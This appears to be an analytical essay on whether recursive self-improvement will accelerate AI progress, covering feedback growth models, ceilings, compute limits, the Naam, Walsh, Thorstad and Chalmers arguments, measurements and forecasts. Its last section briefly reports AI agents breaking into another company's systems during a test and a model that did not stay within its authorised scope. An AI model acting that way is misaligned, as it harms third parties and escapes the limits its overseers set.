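A fitted curve does not explain why growth speeds up or slows down. The usual reason for expecting AI progress to speed up is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

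Whether it would follow depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Let A be the capability of AI and E the research effort:

growth rate of A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes with more effort, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further gains become harder, as in the work of Bloom and colleagues. If AI systems do the research and their effort is proportional to their capability, E can be replaced by A:

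growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is less. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

The table starts each case at a capability of 1 and a growth rate that would double it in a year.

| Case | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | 6 | 380 | Infinite after 4.8 years |
| λ = β | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |
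| λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 42 |
| First case with a ceiling of 1,000 | 6 | 250 | 1,000 |
| First case with a fixed supply of computing power | 3.7 | 12 | 190 |

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) points out that a well-known 1960 model predicted the world's population would become infinite in 2026. An infinite value in a forecast means only that one of the model's assumptions must fail before the predicted date.

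In the first case, progress accelerates even though every improvement is harder than the one before. Each doubling takes 62 per cent more work than the last, but the AI systems work twice as fast as they did at the same stage of the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 19 per cent less time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same distinction between work and calendar time. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore does not settle whether progress will accelerate. With λ at 1, a field with a β of 0.2, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, would be far above the threshold, and one with a β above 3, as they found for the whole economy, would be far below it.

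### Ceilings and scarce computing power

The fourth row of the table adds a ceiling. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* lets its users set limits on how efficient hardware can become. The simplest way to put such a limit K into the formula is to multiply the growth rate by (1 − A/K), as in a logistic curve:

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β) · (1 − A/K)

With a ceiling K of 1,000, capability growth still accelerates. The doubling time falls from 12 months to about three, growth is fastest at 23 per cent of the ceiling, and capability gets very close to 1,000 shortly after the fifth year. It reaches the 500-fold level only about two and a half months later than it would without a ceiling. So λ and β determine whether growth accelerates before it levels off at K.

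The last row concerns computing power. AI researchers need to run experiments, which take chips and time however skilled the researchers are. Suppose that effort depends equally on AI labour and on a fixed supply of computing power, so that E is proportional to the square root of A. Growth then accelerates only if half of λ exceeds β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, half of λ is 0.4, so growth slows down. If labour and computing power cannot replace each other at all, extra AI labour eventually adds nothing, and growth slows down for any β above zero.

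Computing power is not fixed, since companies keep buying chips. If the supply grows exponentially in the last case, capability settles into exponential growth at a rate that depends on the supply. Revenue from better AI pays for more chips, but new factories and power lines take years to build. Amdahl's law also limits experiments whose steps must run in sequence, so time can hold back progress even when chips are plentiful. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell on how such constraints could delay a singularity even after research is automated.

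Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe another way for an acceleration to end. Suppose an AI system needs two processes whose computing costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, the overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

This is the same formula as the S-curve's. If A₂ grows exponentially while A₁ stays constant, the overall efficiency follows an exact logistic curve with A₁ as its ceiling. An S-curve can therefore come from neglecting a single component, and improving that component raises the ceiling. Other components have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

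### Naam's square law

Ramez Naam argues that the difficulty of designing a mind grows faster than the mind's intelligence, which is a case below the threshold. In the version quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, difficulty rises with the square of intelligence, so an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself, and self-improvement would never start.

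The 70 per cent figure is right only if a team of intelligence 1 can design nothing better than a mind of intelligence 1. An AI of intelligence 2 can do twice as much work, so it can design a mind of √2, or 1.4, which is 70 per cent of its own intelligence. But the team in the example has already designed a mind of intelligence 2, so the AI can reach √8, or 2.8. This is the 40 per cent gain in the other version of Naam's argument. A follow-up post, with a chart by one of his readers, starts from this second assumption.

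The chart compares several degrees of difficulty. If difficulty rises as intelligence to the power p, and each generation gets the same time and resources, intelligence approaches a ceiling of 2^(p/(p−1)) times that of the original team.

| p | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (original team = 1) | 2.8 | 4 | 8 | 2,048 |

Naam is right that growth does not run away for any p above 1. But the ceiling depends on p, and a ceiling of 4 would have very different consequences from a ceiling of 2,048. He has no measurement of p.

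The ceiling also depends on the assumption that every generation starts from scratch with the same amount of work. If each generation can build on the designs it inherits, the square law gives steady linear growth with no ceiling, as the feedback formula does when λ = 1 and β = 2. Gwern's reply that an AI system could acquire more computers applies here too, though under the square law a thousandfold gain in intelligence would take a million times the resources.

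### Walsh, Thorstad and their opponents

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh gives a simpler example of progress that continues forever but stays below a limit. Each generation of a system improves by half as much as the one before. If the gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the system's original intelligence, its intelligence never more than doubles. But gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, and their sum grows without limit, so diminishing returns alone do not imply a bound.

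*The Singularity is not coming* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. Researchers choose in turn from 100 possible discoveries, and the first researcher scores 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. A self-improving AI then stagnates unless its computing resources grow exponentially. The result follows largely from assuming that the supply of discoveries is finite, which is the point in dispute.

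Walsh argues that being good at a task is different from being able to improve at it, and he considers this one of his strongest arguments. Deep learning had made computers better at recognising speech, he said, but it had not improved deep learning itself. That was true in 2016, but AI systems now write much of the code in AI laboratories and help to choose experiments. Walsh also doubted that human-level intelligence was a special tipping point. The feedback formula gives that level no special role, but it assumes that AI supplies the research effort. People currently do most of the research, so this assumption becomes realistic at about the level where AI can replace them.

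The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that its intelligence will then grow by several orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate. He calls this claim extraordinary and says its defenders have to account for rising difficulty, bottlenecks, physical constraints and the small performance gains from added computing power. His example of rising difficulty is drug research, which produced more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

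The philosopher David Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In the formula, this requires λ to be at least as large as β at every level. His evidence was that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important, even though the difference in intelligence between them was fairly small. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing intelligent systems. Both replies are sound, and the thesis still lacks evidence for later stages.

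The philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate at which AI improves as the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so, and he expects effort to be high and difficulty low. In one of his illustrations, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad finds that most of Bostrom's reasons describe ordinary improvements, such as training on more data, which could be quick at first without continuing for long.

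Thorstad's weakest claim is that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in performance. He challenged his opponents to find a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR published one the following year. As Walsh says, whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale, so neither side can settle this point by choosing a measure. Thorstad also sets a high standard for a singularity. If an acceleration stopped after a tenfold gain, he would be right about the singularity, but governments and employers would still have a great deal to deal with.

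### Measuring the feedback

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in training raises a model's score by about 15 points. The score therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of computing power, as in Vinge's relation, and exponentially growing inputs have produced linear growth in the score.

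Other figures describe how much AI contributes to its own development, and most come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines full recursive self-improvement as systems that can build their own successors, which Anthropic does not claim to have achieved. It estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but its own models made the ratings. Lines of code merged per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though studies of coding agents give reason to doubt that more lines mean more progress. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending is an input to research, and the output may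 have risen much less.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a given result needs, has grown about threefold a year. Research effort has also grown about threefold a year, so efficiency has risen in proportion to effort.
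2. One more point on the Capabilities Index takes about 15 per cent more efficiency.
3. The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by more than 15 per cent.

The actual figure is based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. The newest model in the comparison scores 16 points higher than the one available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the 15 per cent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

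The true figure for that period is probably lower than 9 per cent, because the engineers were judging their own productivity and their work is only one part of research. If salaries are a third of the cost, as one estimate cited in the paper suggests, and effort responds in the same proportion, a fourfold gain in people's productivity raises total effort by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent a point.

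The threshold is just as uncertain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because they cover different parts of the process. If nothing else changed, the lowest estimate would raise the threshold to about 42 per cent and the highest would lower it to 7 per cent, just below the 9 per cent estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also think the benefit of each extra point is increasing. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

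Smaller experiments suggest that AI takes the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot that picks the low apples. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. According to The Decoder, each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole improvement took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three working years. Six AI models that started from an already highly optimised version made only small contributions. Because the easy improvements had already been made, this result is a poor guide to what AI could do in a newer field.

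### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts based on this evidence differ by decades. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI system that could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
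| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Experts surveyed for METR, August 2025 | Growth in effective computing power (hardware and algorithms) triples by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters in the same study | The same | 8% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
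| Its superforecasters, 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |

Part of the difference is only apparent, since automating AI research is a much narrower achievement than outperforming nearly every professional. OpenAI's date is also a company goal.

Hardly anyone expects AI to reach a fundamental ceiling before 2030, so forecasters don't disagree mainly about ceilings. The early dates don't require an acceleration either. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute estimate that METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. If they keep doubling at that rate from 16 hours in spring 2026, then by the second half of 2028 they would reach tasks that take a person a working year. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would reach such tasks in 2030.

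The later dates can therefore be right only if growth slows soon or benchmark results are a poor guide to performance in ordinary jobs. Growth could slow because computing power, money or data are scarce. Benchmarks would be a poor guide under what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow progress, in which AI improves quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code faster, and slowly at the rest. AI research might then accelerate for a while with little effect on the wider economy.

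The fast forecasts thus differ from the slow ones in assuming that better AI can keep supplying whatever research needs next. The calibration suggests that, as of mid-2026, AI could not yet do so by itself. Because the measured feedback was growing stronger, I would not read this as support for a date as late as 2050, but published estimates vary too widely to confirm 2028.

### Pauses made for safety

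Some slowdowns come from safety problems or local opposition rather than from limits on what engineers can build. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Local opposition has a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

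In a forecast, a pause delays the curve without changing its growth rate or ceiling. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week pause lowers it by about 8 per cent at any later date, and a one-year pause lowers it to one-eighth. Growth can then resume at the old rate, or faster if chips have accumulated during the pause. A lasting legal cap on computing power, however, would act like the fixed supply in the feedback model and could turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

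Pauses in releases can also mislead forecasters who fit curves to past progress. Charts of AI progress usually plot systems by release date, so a company that withholds its best model produces a flat stretch that looks like the top of an S-curve. To tell a pause from a real limit, a forecaster has to know whether the company's unreleased systems were still improving.
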